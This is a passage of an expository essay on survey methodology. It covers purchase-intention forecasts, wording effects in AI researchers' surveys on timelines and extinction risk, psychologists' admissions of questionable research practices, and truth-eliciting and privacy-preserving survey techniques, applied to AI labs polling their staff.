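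A company can also forecast sales by extending its past sales trend, which costs almost nothing. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz, 2000) compared this method with forecasts based on purchase intentions, using four data sets. The intentions-based forecasts were more accurate, and combining several of them cut the error by about a third. This is good evidence that stated intentions contain information that past sales do not, but it covers only products already on the market.

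### Asking changes what people do

A survey can alter the behaviour it is meant to predict. The psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would volunteer for a charity if asked. When the request came, 14 of the 45 people who had made a prediction (31%) agreed, compared with 4% of similar people who had not made one. Fewer people in the first group agreed than had predicted they would, but making the prediction had apparently brought the group's behaviour closer to what it predicted. Later researchers found that asking people about their plans to buy cars or personal computers also raised the share who bought them.

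Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) studied how surveying customers about their purchase intentions affects how well those intentions appear to predict purchases. Unsurveyed customers had given no answers to compare with their purchases, so the researchers estimated their intentions from the answers of similar surveyed customers. They then compared estimated intentions with later purchases in both groups. Across three large field studies, the correlation was on average 58% higher among the surveyed customers. For example, if it were 0.30 among unsurveyed customers, it would be about 0.47 among surveyed ones.

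A company that uses its survey panel to estimate how often people follow through on their intentions will therefore overestimate how often unsurveyed customers do. The effect may fade, however, because in related work by the same researchers, asking customers about their intentions raised the share who bought again, but the increase shrank rapidly.

Juster's results may include some of this effect too. His interviewers asked every household about cars twice before it reported its purchases, and he had no comparison group that wasn't asked. The interviews could have encouraged some of the purchases that make up the gap between 12% and 17%.

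Surveys that ask lab staff about their conduct have the same problem. If a company asks its engineers whether they would report a dangerous test result to someone outside their team, those who say yes may become more likely to do it. That would be good, but their later behaviour would then be a poor guide to how engineers behave at a company that never asked.

### Correcting answers from past sales

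Companies can adjust stated intentions before using them to forecast sales. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) concludes that forecasters need a scale for converting stated intentions into true ones, and that probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no answers. In the simplest version, a company works out how far purchases fell short of stated intentions last time and applies the same discount to the new answers.

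Suppose 30% of respondents said they would buy last year's model and 12% did. The ratio is 12/30, or 0.4. If 40% say they will buy this year's model, the company forecasts

40% × 0.4 = 16%.

The company does not need to know why people overstated their intentions, because the 0.4 figure already includes the combined effect of wishful thinking, a badly worded question and politeness to the interviewer.

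But Juster's formula shows that even this small calculation depends on a guess. Last year's 12% could consist of purchases by 30% of the people who said yes and about 4.3% of those who said no. If both rates stay the same, a rise in yes answers to 40% implies sales of about 14.6%, not 16%. Proportional scaling is exact only if people who say no never buy, or if their purchases happen to rise by the same proportion as those of people who say yes.

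The correction also depends on three broader assumptions:

- The company has seen enough similar outcomes to estimate the ratio.
- The population is stable, so that a given answer still goes with the same chance of buying.
- Nobody chooses an answer in order to move the forecast.

For an established brand of refrigerator, these are often reasonable.

### Applying the correction to lab staff

A household that gives its chance of buying a car is predicting its own decision, but the risk of catastrophe that an AI lab employee estimates depends on the technology, her employer, other companies and governments. She has less private information about that outcome than the household has about its purchase, so correcting her estimate may recover less.

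The lack of outcomes to compare with the estimates is a worse problem. Suppose staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 5%, and five years pass without one. The ratio of outcomes to estimates is then zero, so scaling later estimates by that ratio would reduce them all to zero, even an estimate of 90%. Five years without a catastrophe is some evidence against the highest estimates, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

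A lab could instead calibrate its staff on smaller, more frequent incidents, such as safety tests that a model unexpectedly fails. It would then have to assume that people misjudge rare disasters by the same factor as common mishaps. Juster's data cast doubt on that assumption. Overall, the purchase rate was about 1.4 times the average stated probability. But among households that had no plan to buy and chose the lowest step for the next six months, 8% bought a car. Multiplying the "1 in 100" on the card by 1.4 gives only 1.4%, and multiplying the 2.5% that Juster assigned to this step in his averages gives 3.5%. Errors and surprises can only push such households towards buying, because they already expect not to buy. The scale is also too coarse for catastrophes, since someone who believes the probability is 1% and someone who believes it is 0.01% would have to choose the same step.

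Suppose a lab asks employees whether its next model will pass a particular benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, within six months. The lab will soon know the result and can ask again about other benchmarks. But it will learn from them more slowly than you would expect from the number of answers. A researcher gets 400 outcomes when 400 households predict their own purchases, whereas a lab that asks 50 employees 20 benchmark questions gets 1,000 answers but only 20 outcomes. One strong new model may also determine several of those outcomes at once.

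A correction can also go out of date. If employees gave an average of 30% to events that happened 60% of the time, the lab might double their next estimates. But the employees have seen the same results and may already have raised their estimates to 60%, and doubling those would give 120%. The problem is greater for catastrophes, because the risk from next year's model may come from abilities that no earlier model had. Forecasting that risk is more like stating a long-term intention to buy a new kind of product than planning to replace a refrigerator.

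Past outcomes can even correct for deliberate shading, provided it stays constant. If staff always report half of what they believe, doubling their answers recovers their beliefs. But people may shade more when a release depends on the result, and a ratio calculated from low-stakes questions would then correct too little. Employees who know about the correction can also undo it. Someone who knows that the company doubles every answer, and wants it to use a figure of 20%, will write 10%.

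Repeatedly scoring employees' benchmark forecasts would at least show that something was wrong, though some respondents can also influence the results by deciding how hard to work on the benchmark. If an employee reports half her actual estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, there may never be an outcome that reveals it. A lab that wants to use its staff's benchmark forecasts could start with the test that Armstrong and his colleagues applied to purchase intentions, by checking whether the forecasts beat a line drawn through past scores.

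## Question wording in surveys of AI researchers

Nobody can yet check most of the long-range forecasts that AI researchers make, but survey organisers can test how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has done this since 2016 by sending different wordings to randomly chosen groups of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Three years on, their forecasts are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between the groups still show how wording affects the answers of people who know the subject.

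The organisers promised to anonymise the results, and no product launch depended on them, so respondents had less reason to slant their answers than lab staff do.

### When machines will outperform people

The survey asked when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half of the respondents gave the probability that this would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%. This was 34 years away for respondents given fixed years and 17 years away for those given fixed probabilities. The researchers do not know which version of the question is more accurate and gave the two equal weight, which led to their published date of 2047.

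A single respondent could produce such a gap. Suppose she is asked how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 40 years. She is wary of sounding too sure and answers 10%, 30% and 60%, which implies a 50% chance within about 33 years. If she is asked instead when the chance will reach 50%, she picks a round number that feels neither near nor remote, and answers 15 years. She has no firm date in mind, so her answer depends on how the question is worded.

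Respondents can also take the numbers on a form as a sign of what a normal answer is. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. For one group the highest answer on the scale was "more than 2½ hours", and for another the lowest was "up to 2½ hours". Only 16% of the first group reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with about 38% of the second. People who can't remember exactly seem to assume that the middle of the scale is typical and place themselves relative to it. An AI researcher who sees 10, 20 and 40 years on a form may likewise assume that those are the sensible timescales to consider.

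Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two wordings. That movement is still credible because both rounds used the same two wordings. Even the 2023 fixed-years forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

The gap was much wider when the survey asked about occupations. A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast put an even chance at 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. The gap at even odds was more than 60 years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. This is odd because jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

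In a classic 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that equivalent descriptions can produce different answers. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

It is less certain that the questions about tasks and occupations are equivalent, and they also differed in other ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after people had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task"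 does not. On the fixed-years form, the longest horizon was 50 years for occupations but 40 for tasks, because of an old mistake that the researchers kept so that the survey rounds would stay comparable. The 69-year gap therefore reflects the combined effect of several differences, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the word "occupation" itself.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

Respondents also received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a broader question, with instructions to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

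| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, because the second includes the first. But the group asked about loss of control gave a mean probability 3.2 percentage points higher than the group asked about AI advances in general, a difference that chance would rarely produce with samples of this size. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States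 and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and their answer was about three times as high. A specific story is easier to picture, and people seem to treat that ease as a sign that the event is likely.

The 100-year limit should also lower the answers, but it lowered them by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Either most respondents thought the danger would come within a century if at all, or they paid little attention to the limit.

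The medians make the effect of wording look larger in some ways and smaller in others. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, although the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. This small shift was enough to double the median because people round, and few gave answers between 5% and 10%. If everyone had given exact numbers, the median would probably have moved by about one percentage point.

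An answer of 50% can simply mean "no idea". The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that people gave this answer more often to open questions about probabilities than to questions with a marked scale. If nine of ten answers are near 5% and the tenth is 50%, the mean rises to about 9.5%, while the median stays near 5%.

The largest difference in the table is between the means, and it does not appear in the medians. The mean answer was about 17% across the three extinction questions but 9% for an extremely bad outcome, from largely the same people. If anything, the second figure should be higher, because that question assumed that very capable machines would exist and its worst category was not limited to extinction. Having to make five numbers add up to 100 in the second question may have reminded people of outcomes they otherwise left out.

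The two kinds of question also showed different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the plain extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so a small fall could have gone undetected, but probably not one of five points. Depending on which question it used, a newspaper could have truthfully reported that researchers were becoming less worried or that their worries had not changed.

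Some changes of wording have no visible effect. When the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other half. People may already have had a view on that question, whereas few researchers can have had a settled probability of extinction before taking the survey. Some respondents also plainly misunderstood what they were asked. About 200 gave lower probabilities for longer periods, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once, and the researchers removed those answers.

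### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked some college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction as a percentage, and others to estimate it as odds ("one in X"), with the odds of some rare events as examples. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the wording changed the estimates by a factor of 750,000. That factor would reduce a 5% risk to one in 15 million.

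Very small risks are awkward to write as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero, and few people will write out 0.00001%. On an odds form, one in a million is as easy to write as one in a hundred. But if all the examples on the form are rare events, they may lower the answers by suggesting that the right answer is somewhere among them, just as Schwarz's scales changed how many hours of television people reported. The study changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the factor of 750,000.

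A respondent whose answer can move from 5% to one in 15 million probably had no number in mind beyond "unlikely", so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as a true belief that the percentage form had concealed. Yet the two figures would justify completely different policies. A fairer question would give example probabilities from the whole range, from rolling a six to winning a lottery.

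AI researchers may be less susceptible to question wording than college graduates. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might protect them. They also note that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates of extinction, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought little, but acknowledge that worried people are more likely to think about AI risk. They report that 71% of those who had thought most gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, but also that the median answer in that group was 5%, and these figures cannot both be right. The survey did not give AI researchers the odds form, which would directly test whether they are less susceptible.

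A report can also describe survey answers in words that don't match the question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most closely resembled that scenario. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario could answer 23% without giving any probability to the scenario itself. After criticism, the institute changed its report to match the question.

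### Who answers

However well a question is worded, only some people will answer it. The 2023 survey received responses from 15% of 18,459 working email addresses. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, final version published October 2025), the organisers tried to address this by paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sending at least four reminders. They also described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on extinction would not be the first to sign up.

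Other surveys have had higher response rates. For the survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), organisers spoke to randomly chosen attendees at three conferences, then emailed a link to those who gave an address, and 40% of them completed it. That figure excludes anyone who declined in person, so it somewhat overstates the response rate among everyone approached.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those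 questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would come about. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

Dietterich makes two claims in his objection. One is that the questions push up the answers of people who do reply. The survey gives this some support, since the mean was much lower when extinction was one of five outcomes than when it was the only subject. But respondents could answer 0% to any of the extinction questions, and the median was 5% in most versions. Testing the claim properly would require a group that answered the broad question without seeing the others.

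His other claim, in effect, is that sceptics abandon the survey. Besides the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened it and answered nothing. Even if all of them left in protest and would have given less than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, adding them would lower the share who gave at least 10% only from 38% to about 32%. Such departures therefore cannot explain most of the result, though this calculation leaves out anyone who recognised the survey from its invitation and never opened it.

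In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to keep sceptics from dropping out. They wrote to the field's most cited researchers, asking them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". This was sensible, but sceptics who know their answers are wanted may still think the form gives them no way to express their view.

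Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Absences like hers distort the result only if busy people hold different views from the rest. The organisers partly checked this by looking up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a similar survey from 2019, also found that respondents were less cited and more likely to work in academia.

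Neither imbalance seems to have affected the answers much. Seniority had little effect on estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, and the median estimate for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Giving more weight to the underrepresented groups would therefore barely change the medians. This correction assumes that the industry researchers who replied think like those who didn't. The organisers could not check this because, unlike job titles and citation counts, opinions about extinction are mostly not public.

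Because 85% of those invited did not respond, the data alone rule out very little. If 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6% to 91%, depending on what the others think. Neither extreme is plausible, but having thousands of respondents makes the estimate precise only for the kind of person who responds.

### Slowing or stopping

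AI Impacts has run a newer round of its survey. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. But the paper she and her colleagues published that October covered only 2022 and 2023.

In a different survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity's future. "Somewhat slower" or "much slower" was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27%, and something faster by 38%. Because the questions differed, these results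 don't by themselves show that support for slowing down has grown from about a third to a majority.

The two figures do not measure the change in opinion, though opinion may well have moved that far. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, came with an instruction to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, and did not include stopping as an answer. That assumption matters because a researcher may welcome a slowdown that binds everyone and oppose one that binds only her own country or employer. If a question is about the most advanced models, she can also support a slowdown that would not affect her own work.

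Combining "slow" and "stop" also hides how many people chose each answer. A combined figure of 55% could mean that 45% want to slow development and 10% want to stop it, or the reverse. The American public does distinguish between the two, according to the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used its own question, which may account for some of the spread.

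A majority opinion among AI researchers in general would not show what AI company staff think. The split between industry and academia in the 2023 survey is only a rough guide to staff views, because "industry" includes researchers at any company, and few companies build the most advanced models.

### Wording a staff survey

For a company that surveys its own staff, the difference between tasks and jobs probably matters most. Many AI companies have capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. If a threshold refers to replacing a researcher, a question about whether the model can do a researcher's tasks may get a much higher answer than one about the whole job. An employee might give 60% to the first and 10% to the second, and have a good reason, for example that the model does each step well but loses track of a project after a week.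 The survey should use the wording of the threshold and ask for that reason. (The staff survey behind Anthropic's decision of February 2026 had wording problems of its own.)

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities should matter less for forecasts over three months than over decades, because an employee who uses the model every day has more evidence to draw on. But the dates listed can still influence the answer. Options of one, three and six months suggest that the change is close, while options of one, five and ten years suggest that there is plenty of time.

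For catastrophic risks, the answer format could matter more than any other part of the question. Staff who can only answer in whole percentages cannot report a risk of one in 10,000, and if a company's only examples are rare accidents, staff may give the low estimates it hoped for. The company could ask for both a percentage and odds, and show staff their two answers side by side when they conflict. It should also ask about the total risk before naming any specific way a disaster could happen, and publish the distribution of answers, because a median of 5% can accompany a mean of 9% or 16%.

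Few labs could detect most of these effects in their own data. If answers vary as much as they did in the AI Impacts survey, two random groups of eight employees will differ by about nine percentage points on average by chance. A lab would need around a thousand people in each group to reliably detect a three-point effect like the one from mentioning loss of control. A small survey therefore has to give the same people both wordings and ask them to explain any difference. Some will adjust their second answer to fit the first, which makes the effect look smaller, but the explanations may be more useful to the company than either number.

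Repeating the same questions at each release would also help, since the 2023 forecasts were more informative about the change since 2022 than about the date itself. An employee who thinks a question assumes its own answer should be able to say so on the form, and the company should count the objection with the replies. Otherwise, someone who objects and declines to answer, as Dietterich did, only lowers the response rate slightly.

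## Scientists' admissions of questionable research practices

The AI researchers in those surveys risked little by answering honestly, but a psychologist who admits to questionable research practices risks her reputation if her answer becomes public. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey that asked psychologists whether they had used such practices and tested whether a reward for honesty changed their answers.

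### What psychologists admitted

John and her colleagues emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 of them (36%) responded anonymously. The survey listed ten practices in random order. Most were ways of making results look stronger than they are, and one was outright fraud. For each practice, respondents said whether they had ever done it. They also estimated what percentage of other psychologists had done it, and what percentage of those would admit it.

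The researchers promised to donate to charity for every respondent. In the control group, the donation did not depend on the answers. In the incentive group, the researchers said that its size would depend on how truthful the respondent was, as measured by a published scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, and the scores did determine the donations.

| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, incentive group | Combined estimate |
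|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking the results | 55.9% | 58.0% | 72% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect | 38.2% | 43.4% | 62% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 42% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
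| Rounding a result down to the usual cut-off | 22.0% | 23.3% | 39% |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Claiming without knowing that age, sex and so on made no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

Excluding falsification, the average admission rate was 33.0% in the control group and 36.6% in the incentive group. Only two of the ten differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These were for stopping data collection early and for reporting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted. Admissions of falsifying data were nearly three times as common in the incentive group, but the rate in the control group was so low that chance could explain the difference. The incentive group was also asked to be truthful, so the effect of the money can't be separated from the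 effect of the request.

The last column averages three figures from the incentive group: the admission rate, the respondents' estimate of how many colleagues had engaged in the practice, and a corrected admission rate. The corrected rate is the admission rate divided by the share of offenders that respondents expected to confess. If 20% admit to a practice and respondents think half of those who did it would say so, the corrected rate is 40%.

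The combined estimate is that 9% of psychologists have falsified data. Only 1.7% admitted to it, so the other two figures must average about 20%. The 9% therefore comes mostly from what psychologists suspected of one another.

People who admitted to a practice usually thought they had been right to do it. They rated their own conduct 1.7 on average, on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible). In a follow-up survey, 504 of the original participants rated the same practices in general, whether or not they had used them, and the averages for different fields of psychology ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. Part of this gap arises because people who see nothing wrong with a practice are more likely to use it, and part is probably self-justification. Psychologists who have persuaded themselves that dropping inconvenient data points was good science have little reason to hide it, which may be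 why rewarding honesty had so little effect.

### What a "yes" meant

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that researchers who had done nothing wrong would have had to answer yes to several of the survey's questions. A careful researcher may run dozens of extra checks that no journal would print, and so "fail to report" most of what she measured. Nearly every researcher has left an unsuccessful pilot study out of a paper.

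They also objected to the word "prevalence" in the title of the 2012 paper, because the survey counted people who had used a practice at least once, which doesn't show how often they used it. Nearly everyone has told a lie, for example, though most of what people say is true.

Fiedler and Schwarz ran their own survey of 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association. They reworded seven of the ten items, for example by asking only about measures "relevant for a finding". Respondents who admitted to a practice then estimated the percentage of their published findings in which they had used it. Fiedler and Schwarz multiplied the share of people who admitted to each practice by how often they used it to estimate the share of findings affected. Although 47% of respondents had at some point presented an unexpected result as predicted, this affected an estimated 10% of findings. Similarly,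 22% had rounded down a p-value, in an estimated 3.9% of findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who had used a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

The 10% figure is more useful for deciding which published results to trust, and the 47% figure for estimating how many psychologists have ever used a questionable practice. John and her colleagues made clear that they were counting people, but they also suggested that some of the practices might be the norm in the field, which a count of people who have done something at least once cannot establish.

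German admission rates were generally lower than American ones, but there were exceptions. For example, 47% of the German respondents admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with at most 35% in the United States. The surveys differed in country, wording and procedure, so comparing them can't establish how much the new wording affected the rates. The order of the practices, from most to least common, was much the same in both.

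John and her colleagues had found a clearer effect of question format in a side experiment. They asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices, letting some answer yes or no and others choose from "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently". The yes-or-no group admitted to 3.8 practices on average and the other group to 6.0. Someone who rounded a number down once, years ago, may feel that "no" describes her better than "yes". The change of format raised admissions by about 60%, while the reward for honesty in the main survey had raised them by about 10%. The experiment and the main survey used different people and different lists of practices, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a researcher who wants fuller admissions should look at the response options first.

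The estimates of colleagues' conduct are the least reliable part of the evidence. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands in what share of all hypothesis tests scientists used each practice. Their answers should have been far lower than the share of scientists who had ever used it, but they nearly matched the American admission rates. Fiedler and Schwarz suspect that people answer such questions based on how familiar or plausible a practice sounds.

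### The Bayesian truth serum

Nobody could check what the psychologists had really done, so the researchers could not reward them for being right, as an organisation can when it asks for forecasts and waits for the outcome. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, instead rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. If she chooses answer k, her score is

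ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the share of respondents who chose answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is her own prediction. The first part is positive when her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The sum on the right gives her a reason to predict carefully, because it is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. (In the general version, the sum can carry more or less weight.)

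This should make people honest because they treat their own case as evidence about others. A psychologist who has dropped awkward data will think the practice somewhat more common than colleagues who have not. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

Suppose everyone starts by thinking that either 20% or 40% of psychologists have used a certain practice, and that both are equally likely. Someone who has used it will consider 40% twice as likely as 20%, and predict that 33% will say yes. Someone who hasn't used it will predict 29%. If everyone answers honestly, the first part of the score comes out as follows.

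| True share | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.13 |

The psychologist who has used the practice gives the top row a weight of two-thirds. She expects about 0.05 from answering "yes" and −0.06 from answering "no". Her colleague who hasn't used it expects 0.01 from "no" and −0.10 from "yes". So each expects to do best by telling the truth, even though nobody can check either answer.

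The result holds only in a large group, where one person's answer hardly changes the shares. It also assumes that everyone began with the same view of how common the practice might be, and that each person expects the others to be honest. Respondents must also trust the scoring. The psychologists in the 2012 survey were given a link to the paper but not the details of the scoring, so they had to trust the researchers' claim that lying would reduce the donation.

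Even when all of this holds, the reward has to outweigh the scientist's reluctance to admit the practice. In the example, honesty gains the guilty psychologist about 0.11 units. If each unit is worth $100 to a charity she likes, she will still keep quiet about anything she would mind admitting more than she would mind the charity losing about $11.

The method can be used for beliefs as well as conduct. *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a page from Prelec's university, MIT, describes projects that apply it to medical diagnoses and political forecasts. A lab could ask its staff whether they put the chance of a serious accident above 10%, and how many of their colleagues would say yes. But in a group of 16, each answer shifts the share saying yes by about six percentage points. If even one person predicts that nobody will say yes, the geometric mean of the predictions is zero and the formula breaks down.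 The assumption of a common starting point is also doubtful when only some employees have seen the results of dangerous-capability tests.

### Hiding the individual answer

Rather than reward honesty, a researcher can make it safer by ensuring that no single answer reveals anything definite. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first such method, randomised response, in 1965. Each respondent spins a pointer that only she can see. With probability q it lands on "I have done this", and otherwise on "I have not done this". She says only whether the statement it landed on is true. If a share π of the group has done it, the expected share of "true" answers is

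λ = qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π).

The researcher counts the "true" answers and solves for π:

π = (λ − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

With q = 0.7 and a real share of 30%, 42% of the answers should be "true". Half of the people who say "true" have engaged in the practice, so an interviewer who hears that answer can raise her suspicion from 30% to only 50%.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If 100 people answer a direct question honestly, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 4.6 percentage points. With Warner's method it is about 12 points, and the researcher would need around 725 people to bring it back to 4.6. With 16 people it is about 31 points, which is as large as the share she is trying to measure. If four of the 16 say "true", the estimate is −12.5%.

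A list experiment hides each respondent's answer about a sensitive statement in a total. The researcher gives half of the respondents, chosen at random, a list of four harmless statements and asks only how many apply to them. The other half get the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 1.7 and the second 1.9, about 20% of the second group counted the sensitive statement. Respondents don't say which statements apply to them, but anyone who answers five reveals that the sensitive one does.

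List experiments are even less precise. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate that a typical one has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct survey of 2,000. By their formula, a list experiment with 16 people would have a standard error of about 47 percentage points.

### How large the bias is

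Researchers have nevertheless run hundreds of list experiments, often alongside a direct question on the same subject. The gap between the two results estimates how much people misreport when asked directly. Blair and colleagues collected 264 such comparisons from 30 years of research. They measured what they call sensitivity bias, which includes both social desirability bias and fear of punishment. The table uses corrected figures from their paper's *Errata* where available. A negative number means people admitted less when asked directly.

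| Subject | What researchers expected | Comparisons | Average bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting an authoritarian regime | Overstatement | 21 | +14.2 |
| Criticising an authoritarian regime | Understatement | 13 | −8 |
| Selling one's vote | Understatement | 19 | −8.4 |
| Having voted | Overstatement | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | Understatement | 9 | +4 |
| Religious prejudice | Understatement | 12 | −1 |
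| Prejudice against gay people | Understatement | 16 | −1.0 |
| All subjects where researchers expected understatement | | 196 | −3.5 |
| All subjects where researchers expected overstatement | | 68 | +12 |

The bias is largest on questions where an answer could draw police attention. For prejudice, which researchers had long assumed people would hide, the average bias is close to zero or even in the unexpected direction, which Blair and colleagues say surprised them. The average understatement of 3.5 points is about the same as the rise that John and her colleagues got by rewarding honesty. This may be a coincidence, since the methods and subjects differ.

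The biases vary widely around these averages. For support of authoritarian regimes, the middle half of the true biases probably lies between about 4.5 and 24 points. The experiments are also so imprecise that a small average does not prove that people are honest. Blair and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that they can rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points for most subjects. A smaller bias could still make a staff survey misleading if a decision depended on whether the average was 8% or 15%.

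A list experiment also can't detect self-deception, because it hides a person's answer only from others. In the first large American election survey, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Blair and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to faulty memory rather than embarrassment. The evidence for that is weak, since their estimate of the bias for voting is 7 points, with a plausible range of −1 to 14. Researchers who could compare answers with medical tests have found much more concealment. In one review that Blair and colleagues cite, between 30% and 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use understated it.

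Because list experiments are imprecise, one with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the bias in direct answers is more than 5.6 points. By the same comparison, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People who want to give the approved answer have to guess what their audience approves of, and experts can be bad at this. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's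 main venues, about 5% of all such researchers. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, so the opinions themselves are out of date.

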